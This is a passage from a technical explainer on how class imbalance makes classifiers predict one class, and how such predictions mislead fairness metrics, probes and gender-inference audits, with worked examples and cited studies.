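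Unlike moving the threshold, these methods can change what a network learns, which matters if training has stalled at the stage where every prediction is "man". They don't always improve the features, though. In *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, Obuchi and Tanaka (2024) studied a simplified model with two classes. If both classes are equally spread out and the boundary is halfway between them, the model finds the direction that best separates them when it is trained without reweighting or resampling, however imbalanced the classes are. Their derivation uses a method from physics that isn't mathematically rigorous, but simulations agreed with it closely.

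The result supports an approach that had already worked well in image recognition, which is to train the whole network on the original data and then retrain only its final layer on balanced samples. The earlier layers learn from all the data, and the retraining corrects the bias toward common classes.

Changing ordinary training settings may also be enough. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) found that the advantage of specialised methods nearly disappeared after they tuned settings such as batch size and data augmentation (creating altered copies of training images). Smaller batches helped most when the data were highly imbalanced, even though many contained no examples of the rarest classes. The researchers suggest that small batches reduce overfitting. Most of their evidence comes from tasks with many classes, so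 it may not carry over fully to a two-gender classifier.

### When resampling helps

The evidence for resampling depends heavily on the measure used. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the resampling method SMOTE and reports its own benchmark on tabular data. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on the G-mean, the square root of the product of the two recalls. This is unsurprising, because the G-mean is zero when a classifier never predicts one of the classes. On AUC, SMOTE won only 49.7% of comparisons, so it generally didn't make the scores more informative. Tuning the threshold gave a better G-mean than SMOTE.

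In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026), tuning the threshold alone raised F1 for the rarer class by an average of 0.059 across 45 tasks, while SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised it by 0.076. These results seem more favourable to SMOTE, but both used tuned thresholds, so the fairer comparison is between the two columns below.

| Model | F1 gain, tuned threshold alone | F1 gain, SMOTE and tuned threshold |
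|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

Adding SMOTE was worse than tuning the threshold alone for three of the four types of model, and its whole advantage came from the fourth, the neural network. This may be because the network used early stopping and SMOTE helped it learn the rarer class before training ended, but the study didn't test this. Thirty of the study's 45 tasks used artificial data, so the averages may not match those for real gender classifiers.

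Tuning the threshold helped most when there were 15 to 40 majority examples for each minority example, raising F1 by 0.120 on average. In the range that includes the running example's 9 to 1 ratio, the gain was 0.045. Below 5 to 1, tuning lowered F1 slightly.

Some apparent gains from resampling arise because the developer mistakenly oversampled before separating the training and test data. Copies of the same woman's record can then end up in both. With SMOTE, a synthetic record in the training data may closely resemble a real woman's record in the test data. Recall for women is then higher on the test data than it would be on new people. Intharah and colleagues estimate, from a random sample of published applications, that 37% resampled the whole dataset before splitting it.

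### When resampling spoils the probabilities

The case against resampling is strongest when people use the probabilities themselves. In 2022, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that correcting for imbalance didn't improve the AUC of logistic regression models but made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer class.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) found much the same with several kinds of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None of the three resampling methods systematically improved AUC, and all three generally worsened the Brier score. In one dataset, where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.83 with or without oversampling, so the resampled model still ranked people well. But oversampling raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162, much worse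 than the 0.038 it would have scored by giving everyone a 4% probability.

Some methods of correcting class imbalance harm calibration more than others. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared methods on five datasets using expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.058 with reweighting, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. On the most imbalanced dataset, with a ratio of 70 to 1, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395.

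Liu attributes that extreme result mainly to the training set having only about 50 examples, because a second model trained on equally few examples did just as badly. But the second training set was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of changing the base rate. A set of 50 examples with the original proportions would have been a better control, though it might have contained only one minority example.

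Reweighting had a small effect probably because Liu used random forests and gradient boosting. In logistic regression, reweighting and exact duplication give the same solution, so they distort the probabilities equally.

Correcting for the base rate repaired the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE. Random undersampling changes the proportions of men and women but, on average, preserves the distribution of features within each group. SMOTE also changes the distribution of the women's features, because it adds artificial examples that lie between real ones. For SMOTE, Liu instead used separate data to learn how the scores relate to actual frequencies, which lowered the error from 0.061 to 0.021.

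That repair also lowered F1 from 0.546 to 0.511, because the labels were still assigned at a threshold of 0.5. In a gender classifier, correcting the probabilities can move women's scores back below the threshold, so that the classifier again labels no one "woman". A developer who wants both accurate probabilities and "woman" labels has to move the threshold after the correction.

### Why a failed probe doesn't show that gender is absent

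Researchers sometimes train a classifier, called a probe, to test whether another model's outputs or internal representations reveal gender. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that people often take low accuracy as a sign that the property is absent or unusable. But a probe can return a single class for any of the reasons above. In the running example at D = 1, even the most accurate probe would label almost everyone "man".

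A linear probe can miss gender information that depends on combinations of features, because it only adds up weighted features. In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), a non-linear probe could still recover gender from a speech-recognition model, especially from its early layers, after researchers had removed the information that linear probes could use. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) used simple tests that don't involve training a classifier, and found gender bias in word representations that linear probes had missed.

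Using several kinds of probe makes a null result more convincing. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried to remove gender from representations of short biographies, where always guessing the majority gender would be right 53.7% of the time. Three additional probes reached 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. On another dataset, with a baseline of 50.1%, one probe reached 52.9% and another 57.3%. Someone who had used only the weaker probe would have underestimated how much information remained.

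More powerful probes carry the opposite risk, because they can memorise their training data. Belinkov describes a control that retrains the probe on random labels. If the probe does almost as well on these, its success on the real labels is little evidence about what the representations contain. Even a genuine success shows only that gender information is available, not that the original model uses it.

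Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of the majority baseline in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*. They had six language models act as librarians and answer emails signed with equal numbers of typically male and female names, then trained three kinds of classifier to guess the sender's sex from the reply. Because the groups were equal, a classifier that always answered "male" would score about 50%, rather than the 90% it would score if 90% of the senders were male.

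For five of the six models, the classifiers scored between 49.6% and 51.9%. For the sixth, Llama-3.1, logistic regression reached 55.0%, a statistically significant difference. The only word with a significant effect was "dear", which appeared in 66.2% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men. The same classifiers predicted the sender's role, such as student or professor, far better than chance for most of the models, so the method could detect large differences.

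Even if all three classifiers perform at chance, the replies may still contain systematic differences between groups, although Wang and colleagues write that one can then be confident there are none. In their own data for Llama-3.1, guessing "female" whenever the reply contained "dear" and "male" otherwise would be correct about 58.9% of the time. That is more accurate than all three trained classifiers, two of which didn't differ significantly from chance.

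The classifiers also used at most 120 common words from the replies, and the researchers had hidden titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." so that the classifiers couldn't rely on them. They could therefore have missed differences in rarer words, word order or the quality of the advice.

The significance test was also strict, comparing the average accuracy from five rounds of testing with 50% at a cut-off of 0.0028 to allow for multiple comparisons. With only five rounds, a two-sided test at that level requires a difference of about 6.6 standard errors. Sampling error alone is about one percentage point for 2,500 replies, so a classifier would typically need an accuracy of 56% or 57% to reach significance. Llama-3.1 reached it at 55.0% only because its five results were unusually consistent. For the other models, a confidence interval would be more informative than a finding of no significant difference.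 For example, logistic regression scored 49.96% on GPT-4o's replies, which makes a true accuracy above about 52% unlikely for that classifier and those words.

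## How single-class predictions pass fairness tests

When an audit uses gender only to group people, the model can also give everyone the same label, for example by rejecting every job applicant. It then gets a perfect score on several well-known fairness measures.

### Four fairness measures

Suppose the 900 men and 100 women in the running example apply for jobs, and 5% of each group (45 men and 5 women) are qualified. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant is qualified, and Ŷ = 1 mean that the model accepts the applicant.

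- Demographic parity requires the model to accept the same share of women and men: P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man). This share is called the selection rate.
- Equal opportunity requires it to accept the same share of qualified women and qualified men: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, man). In other words, recall for "qualified" is equal.
- Equalised odds adds the same condition for unqualified applicants: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, man).
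- Predictive parity requires the accepted women and accepted men to be qualified equally often: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, woman) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, man). In other words, precision is equal.

Exact equality is rare, so researchers usually report the difference or the ratio between the two groups (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024). The next table compares two constant models with a selective one that accepts 45 men (36 qualified) and 4 women (3 qualified).

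| | Reject everyone | Accept everyone | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 5% | 97.9% |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0 | 1 point |
| Ratio of selection rates, women to men | 0/0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
| Equalised odds, larger gap | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
| Predictive parity gap | 0/0 | 0 | 5 points |

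The model that rejects everyone is 95% accurate and has no measured disparity, but an employer using it would never hire anyone. The selective model is more accurate and finds most of the qualified applicants, yet it scores worse on every fairness measure that can be calculated for both. Its 20-point gap in equal opportunity would be zero if it had accepted one more qualified woman, four of the five instead of three.

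*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) defines demographic parity as statistical independence between the prediction and the protected attribute, here gender. Equalised odds requires the same independence among people with the same true outcome. A constant prediction is independent of every other variable, so a model that predicts only one gender meets both conditions on any data.

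Predictive parity covers only the people the model accepted, so its denominator for women is the number of women accepted, which can be zero. The other measures divide by the total number of women, or of qualified women, which the model can't change.

Researchers proposed equalised odds partly to fix two flaws in demographic parity that Agarwal and colleagues describe. A model can satisfy demographic parity by assessing men carefully and picking women at random, as long as the selection rates match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever men and women are qualified at different rates. Equalised odds has neither flaw, but a model that predicts the same class for everyone still passes it. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) points out that a perfect model always satisfies equal opportunity. An equal opportunity gap of zero can therefore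 come from a model that makes no mistakes or from one that accepts nobody.

The ratio of selection rates also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. For a model that rejects everyone, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0/0, but the ratio of rejection rates is 100% / 100% = 1, a perfect score.

### When no fair predictor beats a constant one

In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove that for some data sources, the best constant predictor is as accurate as any predictor that satisfies equal opportunity. This holds even if the predictor knows each person's gender and can make some decisions at random. Earlier versions of the result also required differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output.

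One of their examples can be checked by hand. Scaled up to 800 applicants with a test score, it looks like this:

| Applicants | Number | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Women, low score | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| Women, high score | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Men, low score | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Men, high score | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Accepting everyone is the correct decision for 520 applicants, or 65%. The most accurate rule rejects only the women with low scores, the one group in which most people are unqualified. It makes the correct decision for 550 applicants, or 68.75%, but it accepts all 310 qualified men and only 75 of the 210 qualified women.

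Equal opportunity requires the model to reject the same share of qualified men as of qualified women. Rejecting enough low-scoring women to lower recall for women by one percentage point gains about 0.5 correct decisions. Lowering recall for men by one point loses at least 2.1 correct decisions, because most men in both score groups are qualified. The model therefore can't reject anyone without either losing accuracy or breaking equal opportunity.

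The theorem requires a probabilistic data source, in which people with the same inputs can have different outcomes. If the inputs fully determined the outcome, a perfect predictor would exist and would satisfy equal opportunity. Pinzón and colleagues also show that the problem does not arise if each gender includes some people who are more likely than not to be qualified and some who are less likely than not. In the example above, no men are in the second group.

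The job applicants in the running example probably meet this condition if the inputs are informative. With a base rate of 5%, many men and many women are unlikely to be qualified, so the condition holds as long as the model can also identify a few of each who probably are. The selective model could then reach equal opportunity by accepting each of its 45 chosen men with 75% probability. Recall would be 60% for both genders, and expected accuracy would be about 97.2%, still above 95%. However, this would reject an average of nine additional qualified men without helping any women.

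If the inputs are too weak for any predictor to be more accurate than rejecting everyone, dropping the fairness requirement would not help.

The theorem does not cover most data sources, and it does not rule out non-constant predictors that satisfy equal opportunity. It also requires exact equality. In the example with 800 applicants, allowing even a small gap would let a model do slightly better than accepting everyone. The limit also holds for equalised odds, which is stricter than equal opportunity, but the proof method does not work for demographic parity. Accuracy is the theorem's only measure of success, so a predictor less accurate than the constant rule might still be preferable when some errors are worse than others.

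### Sufficiency and constant decisions

Predictive parity is closely related to sufficiency, which requires accepted women to be qualified at the same rate as accepted men, and rejected women at the same rate as rejected men. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses "predictive parity" for both requirements together, while other authors use it only for the one about accepted applicants.

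Predictive parity and sufficiency differ when a model makes the same decision for everyone. Predictive parity is then undefined, because one of the two decisions has no people in it. Sufficiency can still be tested, because it applies only to combinations of gender and decision that actually occur. If a model rejects everyone, the share of rejected women who are qualified is the base rate among women, and likewise for men. The model passes if the two base rates are equal, as in the running example. If 8% of the women and 5% of the men were qualified, it would fail, even though it treats everyone identically. The failure would reflect a difference between the applicants, not in how the model assesses them.

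Sufficiency also allows decisions that most people would call discriminatory. Benger and Ligett show that a model that accepts every woman and rejects every man always passes, because the people who receive each decision are all the same gender, which leaves nothing to compare. Its demographic parity gap would be 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

A model can pass a sufficiency test even if its predictions are constant for only one gender. Suppose 2 of 100 female applicants and 45 of 900 male applicants are qualified for a job. The model rejects all the women and accepts 50 men, 28 of whom are qualified. Of the 850 rejected men, 17 are qualified. This is 2%, the same share as among the rejected women, so sufficiency holds.

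A model that isn't constant can also pass. Benger and Ligett presented a method for finding the most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency, and tested it on Californian census data by predicting whether people's income exceeded a set amount. Precision for men and women differed by about half a percentage point on average. Accuracy was 81.67%, compared with 81.90% without the fairness requirement.

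### How often zero gaps occur by chance

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2023) studied six fairness measures without using any particular model. They generated all 553,270,671 possible pairs of contingency tables for 56 people in two groups and treated each pair as equally likely. They calculated how often each measure was exactly zero, which they call perfect fairness, and how often it was undefined.

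Demographic parity and accuracy equality, which compares the two groups' accuracy, were the most stable. Their chance of being exactly zero stayed nearly constant whatever the proportions of the classes and groups, and they were undefined only if one group was missing. Equal opportunity was much more likely to be zero when few people were qualified. For example, with one qualified person in each group, the gap can only be −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 whenever the model accepts both or rejects both. Predictive parity was the least stable and was often undefined when one group was very small.

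Real models don't produce all tables equally often, and the researchers acknowledge that zeros and undefined values may be more common with only 56 people than in larger datasets. So they also trained six kinds of classifier on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with women as the protected group. They used samples of 1,100 people, varied the share of high earners from 1% to 99%, and repeated every test 50 times.

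When 1% of people were high earners, each test set contained only about four of them, roughly two women and two men, so the equal opportunity results were erratic. At that rate, the nearest-neighbours classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.500 in all 50 repetitions. It almost certainly predicted a low income for everyone, which would have made its demographic parity gap zero every time. The AUC must have been computed from labels instead of scores.

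Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that demographic parity and accuracy equality are the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. Both are reliable in that they are stable, but neither is good at detecting a constant model. The demographic parity gap is always zero for a model that rejects everyone. The model's accuracy equality gap equals the difference in base rates between the groups, which is also zero in the running example. An undefined value for predictive parity is inconvenient, but it shows the auditor that the model accepted nobody in one of the groups.

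### When both the outcome and the groups are imbalanced

Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, studied data in which one outcome is rare and one group is small. Their main dataset contains a million artificial bank records modelled on real ones. About 1.1% are fraudulent, and about 4.3% belong to people aged 50 or over. They measured fairness by dividing the share of older people flagged for fraud by the share of younger people flagged. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and they accepted values between 0.8 and 1.2.

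They trained four ordinary classifiers and one method designed to reduce bias, using four versions of the training data:

| Training data | Share aged 50 or over | Share fraudulent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 4.3% | 1.1% | four of five methods flagged nobody |
| Balanced by age | 50% | 1.1% | four of five methods flagged nobody |
| Balanced by fraud | 4.3% | 50% | ratios from 1.10 to 1.31 |
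| Balanced by both | 50% | 50% | ratios from 1.14 to 1.22 |

In the first two rows, all four methods, including the bias-reduction method, had an accuracy of 99% and an undefined ratio. The bias-reduction method had therefore removed no measurable bias. Balancing the outcomes fixed this, but balancing the age groups didn't. The methods had predicted a single class because fraud was rare, not because there were few older people.

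Two further datasets grouped people by sex. One contained 15,420 vehicle insurance claims, 6% of them fraudulent and 16% from women. The other contained 307,511 credit records, 8% of them labelled fraudulent and 65% belonging to women. Without rebalancing, logistic regression and a support vector machine flagged nobody in either dataset, with accuracies of 93% and 92%. A random forest caught about 2% of the insurance fraud, but its ratio was still undefined, presumably because it flagged no women.

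When a model rarely predicts one class, the fairness ratio can be extreme instead of undefined. Logistic regression trained on all 900,000 bank records in the training set caught almost no fraud and had a ratio of 53. That ratio is of little use for predicting how the model would treat older people if it flagged fraud more often.

The benefits of balancing are probably smaller than they look. Yalcin and colleagues say they kept the original proportions in the test data, but they report that logistic regression had an accuracy, recall and precision of 76% to 77% on the data balanced by both age and fraud. With 1.1% fraud, a classifier with that accuracy and recall would have a precision of only about 3%. The ordinary classifiers' results must therefore come from balanced test data, which makes them look far more useful than they would be in a bank.

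The researchers also propose searching for the training proportions that best combine fairness with a high MCC, but this search can select a nearly constant model. On the bank data, it chose a version of naive Bayes with a ratio of 1.000 and an accuracy of 11%, which flagged about nine people in ten. On a larger test of the insurance claims, another version had a ratio of 0.999 between the sexes and an accuracy of 12%. The combined score adds the two losses, so a perfect ratio made up for nearly worthless predictions.

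Some of the good ratios were also due to luck. The search on the bank data used tests of 1,000 records, which would contain about 11 cases of fraud. The selected version of logistic regression had a ratio of 1.001 in one of these small tests, but 0.231 on 100,000 records.

### How training for parity can favour the majority

Developers can build demographic parity into training by searching for the most accurate model that has equal selection rates across groups. A model that predicts the same class for everyone always meets that requirement, so it is always a permitted solution, however difficult the data are. *The Limits of Demographic Parity in AI Models* (2025) adds that this kind of training can favour the majority group. It proposes a method based on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to perform well on the worst case among a range of possible data distributions.

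A small change to the running example shows how the majority can determine everyone's outcome. Suppose 20 of the 100 women are qualified and the inputs identify them perfectly. Of the 900 men, 45 are qualified, but the inputs don't distinguish them from the other men. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate model accepts the 20 qualified women and rejects everyone else, making 45 errors.

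Demographic parity rules this out. For each woman the model accepts, it must also accept nine men, of whom 8.55 on average will be unqualified. Accepting the woman adds one correct decision, but accepting the men loses about eight. The most accurate model with equal selection rates therefore rejects everyone, including the 20 qualified women, because it can't tell which men are qualified.

If the group sizes were reversed, with 900 women and 100 men and the same percentages qualified, the best model with equal selection rates would accept 20% of each group. It would accept all 180 qualified women and 20 men chosen at random. The information about each gender is as good as before, but the result shifts in the other direction because women are now the larger group.

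### What fairness toolkits return

A model that rejects everyone gets a perfect score when fairness is measured as the difference in selection rates between groups. The documentation of Fairlearn, a Python toolkit, defines demographic parity difference as the largest group selection rate minus the smallest, so 0 means all groups have the same rate. The yardstick package for R uses the same calculation. Its *Demographic parity* documentation adds that the definition does not depend on the true outcome, so the metric can't be used to tell whether the model accepted any qualified person.

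Fairlearn also offers a ratio, which divides the smallest selection rate by the largest. When every group's selection rate is zero, the ratio is 0/0, and what the user sees depends on the software. Ordinary computer arithmetic returns "nan" unless the program handles this case separately, and Yalcin and colleagues report their undefined ratios as "nan". AIF360, another Python toolkit, has a zero_division setting for its ratio, with "warn" as the default. In scikit-learn's setting of the same name, "warn" means returning 0 with a warning.

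A substitute value of 0 means perfect parity for a difference but the worst possible disparity for a ratio. According to Lightning AI's *Group Fairness* documentation, a lower ratio means more discrimination. A model that rejects everyone has a ratio of 0/0, with no accepted applicants to base a value on. If software replaced that ratio with 0, the model would appear to discriminate as much as possible, while replacing it with 1 would make the model appear perfectly fair.

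Undefined values can also confuse users who don't expect them. In a GitHub discussion of the fairmodels package, *Fairmodels produce issue for output variable as protected variable*, a user asked about a result of NA, meaning "not available". Someone replied that the cause was probably division by zero and that the table of counts "has to be somewhat populated". They added that the package deliberately produces an undefined value when a measure is zero, to avoid showing false information. This makes the problem harder to miss than a zero, which would look reassuring.

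Differences avoid division by zero here, which is one reason Brzezinski and colleagues prefer them. But when a model accepts very few people, differences and ratios can give very different impressions. If it accepts two of the 900 men and none of the 100 women, the difference is only 0.2 percentage points, while the ratio is 0. Accepting one woman would raise the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0 to 4.5.

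### Were these measures meant to detect useless models?

One could object that parity measures were never designed to show whether a model is useful. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* describes demographic parity as a way to assess allocation harms, which occur when a system distributes opportunities or resources differently across groups. A model that rejects everyone distributes no opportunities, so no group gets fewer than another. On this view, the score of zero is correct, and the auditor should measure usefulness separately.

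This is a fair defence of the definition, and methods such as that of Agarwal and colleagues treat usefulness separately, by minimising errors subject to a fairness requirement. But the separate measure must be able to detect the problem. If an auditor uses accuracy, a model that rejects everyone in the running example scores 95% with no measured disparity, and the auditor could easily approve it. The same model's balanced accuracy would be 50%, which is no better than chance.

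A demographic parity gap of zero is poor evidence of fairness when a model rejects everyone. Suppose a hiring model gives every man a score of 0.3 and every woman 0.1, regardless of qualifications. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejects everyone and the gap is zero. If the employer then lowers the threshold to 0.2 to fill some jobs, the model accepts every man and no women, and the gap becomes 100 percentage points. The scores already favoured men at the higher threshold, but the audit could not detect this while the model was rejecting everyone.

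## Audits in which a model supplies the gender labels

Auditors comparing how a company treats men and women often have no record of anyone's gender. They usually rely instead on inferred gender labels, which a model or tool assigns from a name, a face or a piece of text.

Suppose an employer considers the 1,000 people in the running example and hires 270 of the 900 men and 20 of the 100 women. The hiring rate is 30% for men and 20% for women, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the labelling tool returns "man" for everyone, the auditor sees 1,000 men, 29% of them hired, and cannot calculate the gap because the hiring rate for women is undefined (0/0).

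In this example, the selection rates differ by 10 points, but the auditor can't see the gap because the classifier puts everyone in one group. With only one group, the largest and smallest selection rates are both 29%, so by Fairlearn's definitions the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1, which are perfect scores. Software may therefore make this case look like that of a hiring model that rejects every applicant, where the gap really is zero.

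### How labelling errors shrink the gap

Most tools use both labels but get some of them wrong. Let r_M and r_W be the true hiring rates for men and women, and let P_M and P_W be the tool's precision for "man" and "woman". Assume that labelling errors are unrelated to hiring within each gender, so that the employer hires mislabelled women at the same rate as other women, and likewise for men. Each labelled group is then a mixture:

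- hiring rate of people labelled "man" = P_M × r_M + (1 − P_M) × r_W
- hiring rate of people labelled "woman" = P_W × r_W + (1 − P_W) × r_M

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (P_W + P_M − 1) × true gap

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove this for demographic parity in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*. The same formula holds for equal opportunity if precision is calculated only among qualified applicants. The next table applies the formula to the employer's 10-point gap.

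| Labelling tool | People labelled "woman" | Precision, "woman" | Precision, "man" | Factor | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10 points |
| Useful classifier | 180 | 50% | 98.8% | 0.49 | 4.9 points |
| Best rule at D = 1 | 7.6 | 59% | 90.4% | 0.49 | 4.9 points |
| Nearly single-class | 6 | 50% | 90.2% | 0.40 | 4.0 points |
| Random, 10% "woman" | 100 | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
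| "Always man" | 0 | 0/0 | 90% | undefined | undefined |

The useful classifier and the best rule at D = 1 both roughly halve the measured gap, although the classifier recognises 90 of the 100 women and the rule only four or five. The size of the reduction depends on precision, the share of "woman" labels that belong to women, and half of the useful classifier's "woman" labels belong to men.

The bigger problem with near-collapse is that the "woman" group becomes tiny. With stated gender for 1,000 people, the 10-point gap is about 2.3 times its standard error. The auditor would need about 3,000 people to reach the same ratio with the useful classifier's labels, and about 54,000 with labels from the best rule at D = 1, because that rule labels fewer than eight people in every thousand "woman".

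Random labels also mislead, because they create two groups of reasonable size with nearly the same hiring rate, so the employer appears to treat men and women equally. Lamy and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem because random labels contain no information about gender, which they describe as equivalent to not measuring gender at all.

Their main purpose was to train fair models using unreliable labels. If the factor is 0.49 and a developer wants a true gap of at most 4 points, training has to keep the measured gap below about 2 points. An auditor can divide the measured gap by the factor to estimate the true gap. Both uses require knowing the tool's precision, which usually means collecting stated gender from a sample of the same population.

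### When the errors are related to the outcome

The formula fails if the people the tool mislabels are hired at different rates from others of the same gender. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) restates Lamy and colleagues' result as a proportionality between the measured and true gaps, and notes that this assumes independent errors.

Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a name-based tool labels all the men correctly but only 40 of the women, because the other 60 have names that are rare in its data. The employer discriminates against people with unfamiliar names and hires 270 of the men, 14 of the 40 recognised women and six of the other 60. The hiring rate is then 35% for people labelled "woman" and about 29% (276 out of 960) for people labelled "man". The audit would show women ahead by about 6 points, when their actual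 hiring rate is 20%, 10 points below the men's 30%. Dividing the measured gap by the correction factor, here 0.94, would make the error slightly worse.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a similar problem with inferred race. It finds that a regression using inferred labels estimates weighted mixtures of the effects for different groups, with weights that depend on who is mislabelled as what. It attributes correlated errors to geographic and socioeconomic patterns. First names vary with age and country of origin, so inferred gender could easily have the same problem.

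### Correcting an estimated share of women

Sometimes an auditor only wants to know what share of a group are women. Let s be the true share and q the share the tool labels "woman". The tool gives that label to the women it recognises and the men it mislabels:

q = recall for women × s + (1 − recall for men) × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives:

s = (q + recall for men − 1) / (recall for women + recall for men − 1)

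Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Researchers now use it when a language model grades text. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses it and requires a nonzero denominator. The useful classifier labels 18% of the running example "woman" and has a recall of 90% for both genders, so the formula gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10, the correct share of women.

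A tool that always answers "man" has a recall of 0 for women and 1 for men, so the formula gives (0 + 1 − 1) / (0 + 1 − 1) = 0/0. The result is undefined because the tool's labels are the same whatever the true share is.

The denominator is Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. For the best rule at D = 1, J is 0.041, so one extra "woman" label per 1,000 people raises the estimated share by 2.4 percentage points. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the 95% interval for that share would run from about −3% to 23%, even if the auditor knew both recalls exactly. For the useful classifier, it would run from 7% to 13%.

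If an auditor uses error rates from an earlier test, the formula may give an impossible number instead of 0/0. The nearly single-class classifier had a recall of 3% for women and 99.7% for men. If it labels nobody in a new group "woman", the formula estimates that −12.5% of the group are women.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an empty column in a different task. A language model meant to catch faults in conversations with a food-ordering agent flagged none in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The paper concludes that a measured rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data.

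Finding no "woman" labels gives no information about the share of women if the model's recall for women might be zero. If independent tests have shown that recall is above zero, the result can limit how large that share is. For example, if a gender tool recognises 20% of women and never mislabels men, finding no "woman" labels among 1,000 people would put the share of women below about 1.5%.

### Counting faces on American television

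*Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV*, the 2020 study of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, shows how the correction works with a good classifier. The researchers trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on 12,669 faces that they had labelled by hand as male-presenting or female-presenting. They then compared its labels with human labels on another 6,000 faces:

| | Labelled male | Labelled female | Row total |
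|---|---|---|---|
| Male, by human label | 4,058 | 51 | 4,109 |
| Female, by human label | 118 | 1,773 | 1,891 |

The 28.9% of news faces labelled female, mentioned earlier, were 72.5 million out of 250.9 million. The researchers estimated that 5.0 million of the faces labelled male were female and 2.0 million of those labelled female were male. Correcting these errors should raise the number of female faces to 75.5 million, or 30.1%. The study reports 76.5 million and 30.4%, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake, since its corrected totals add up to a million more faces than the original total.

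This correction uses precision, which depends on the proportions of men and women in the 6,000 faces. The formula based on recall gives a similar result, 29.9%, because the proportions in the news programmes are close to those in the sample. The two methods' estimates can differ considerably for other material. If only 10% of the faces in a programme were female, the precision method would estimate 12.7%, while the recall method would give the correct 10%.

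The two methods also differ if the classifier labels every face male. The recall method gives 0/0. The precision method gives a plausible 31.5% for every channel and every year, but this is just the share of faces in the sample that human labellers marked female.

The 31.5% has a margin of error of 1.2 points, so both corrected estimates fall just below its range. This may be because the sample came from the whole dataset, which includes commercials, while the 28.9% covers only news.

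The study found that the ratio of female to male screen time rose from 0.41 to 0.54 over the decade. It did not apply the correction to its main results, but this probably made little difference to the trends. A ten-point rise in the true share of women among the faces would appear as a rise of about nine points with a J of 0.925, compared with 0.4 points under the best rule at D = 1.

### Vision-language models that guess "male"

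A tool may return only one gender because its training data is skewed, or because the inputs show no sign of gender and the tool must still choose one. In the test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues described earlier, four open models had to guess the gender of obscured figures at work. The next table shows how often each model answered "male", next to the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

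| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Delivery driver | 7.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chef | 26.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
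| Florist | 66.0% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Waiter | 69.8% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Librarian | 84.9% | 63% | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
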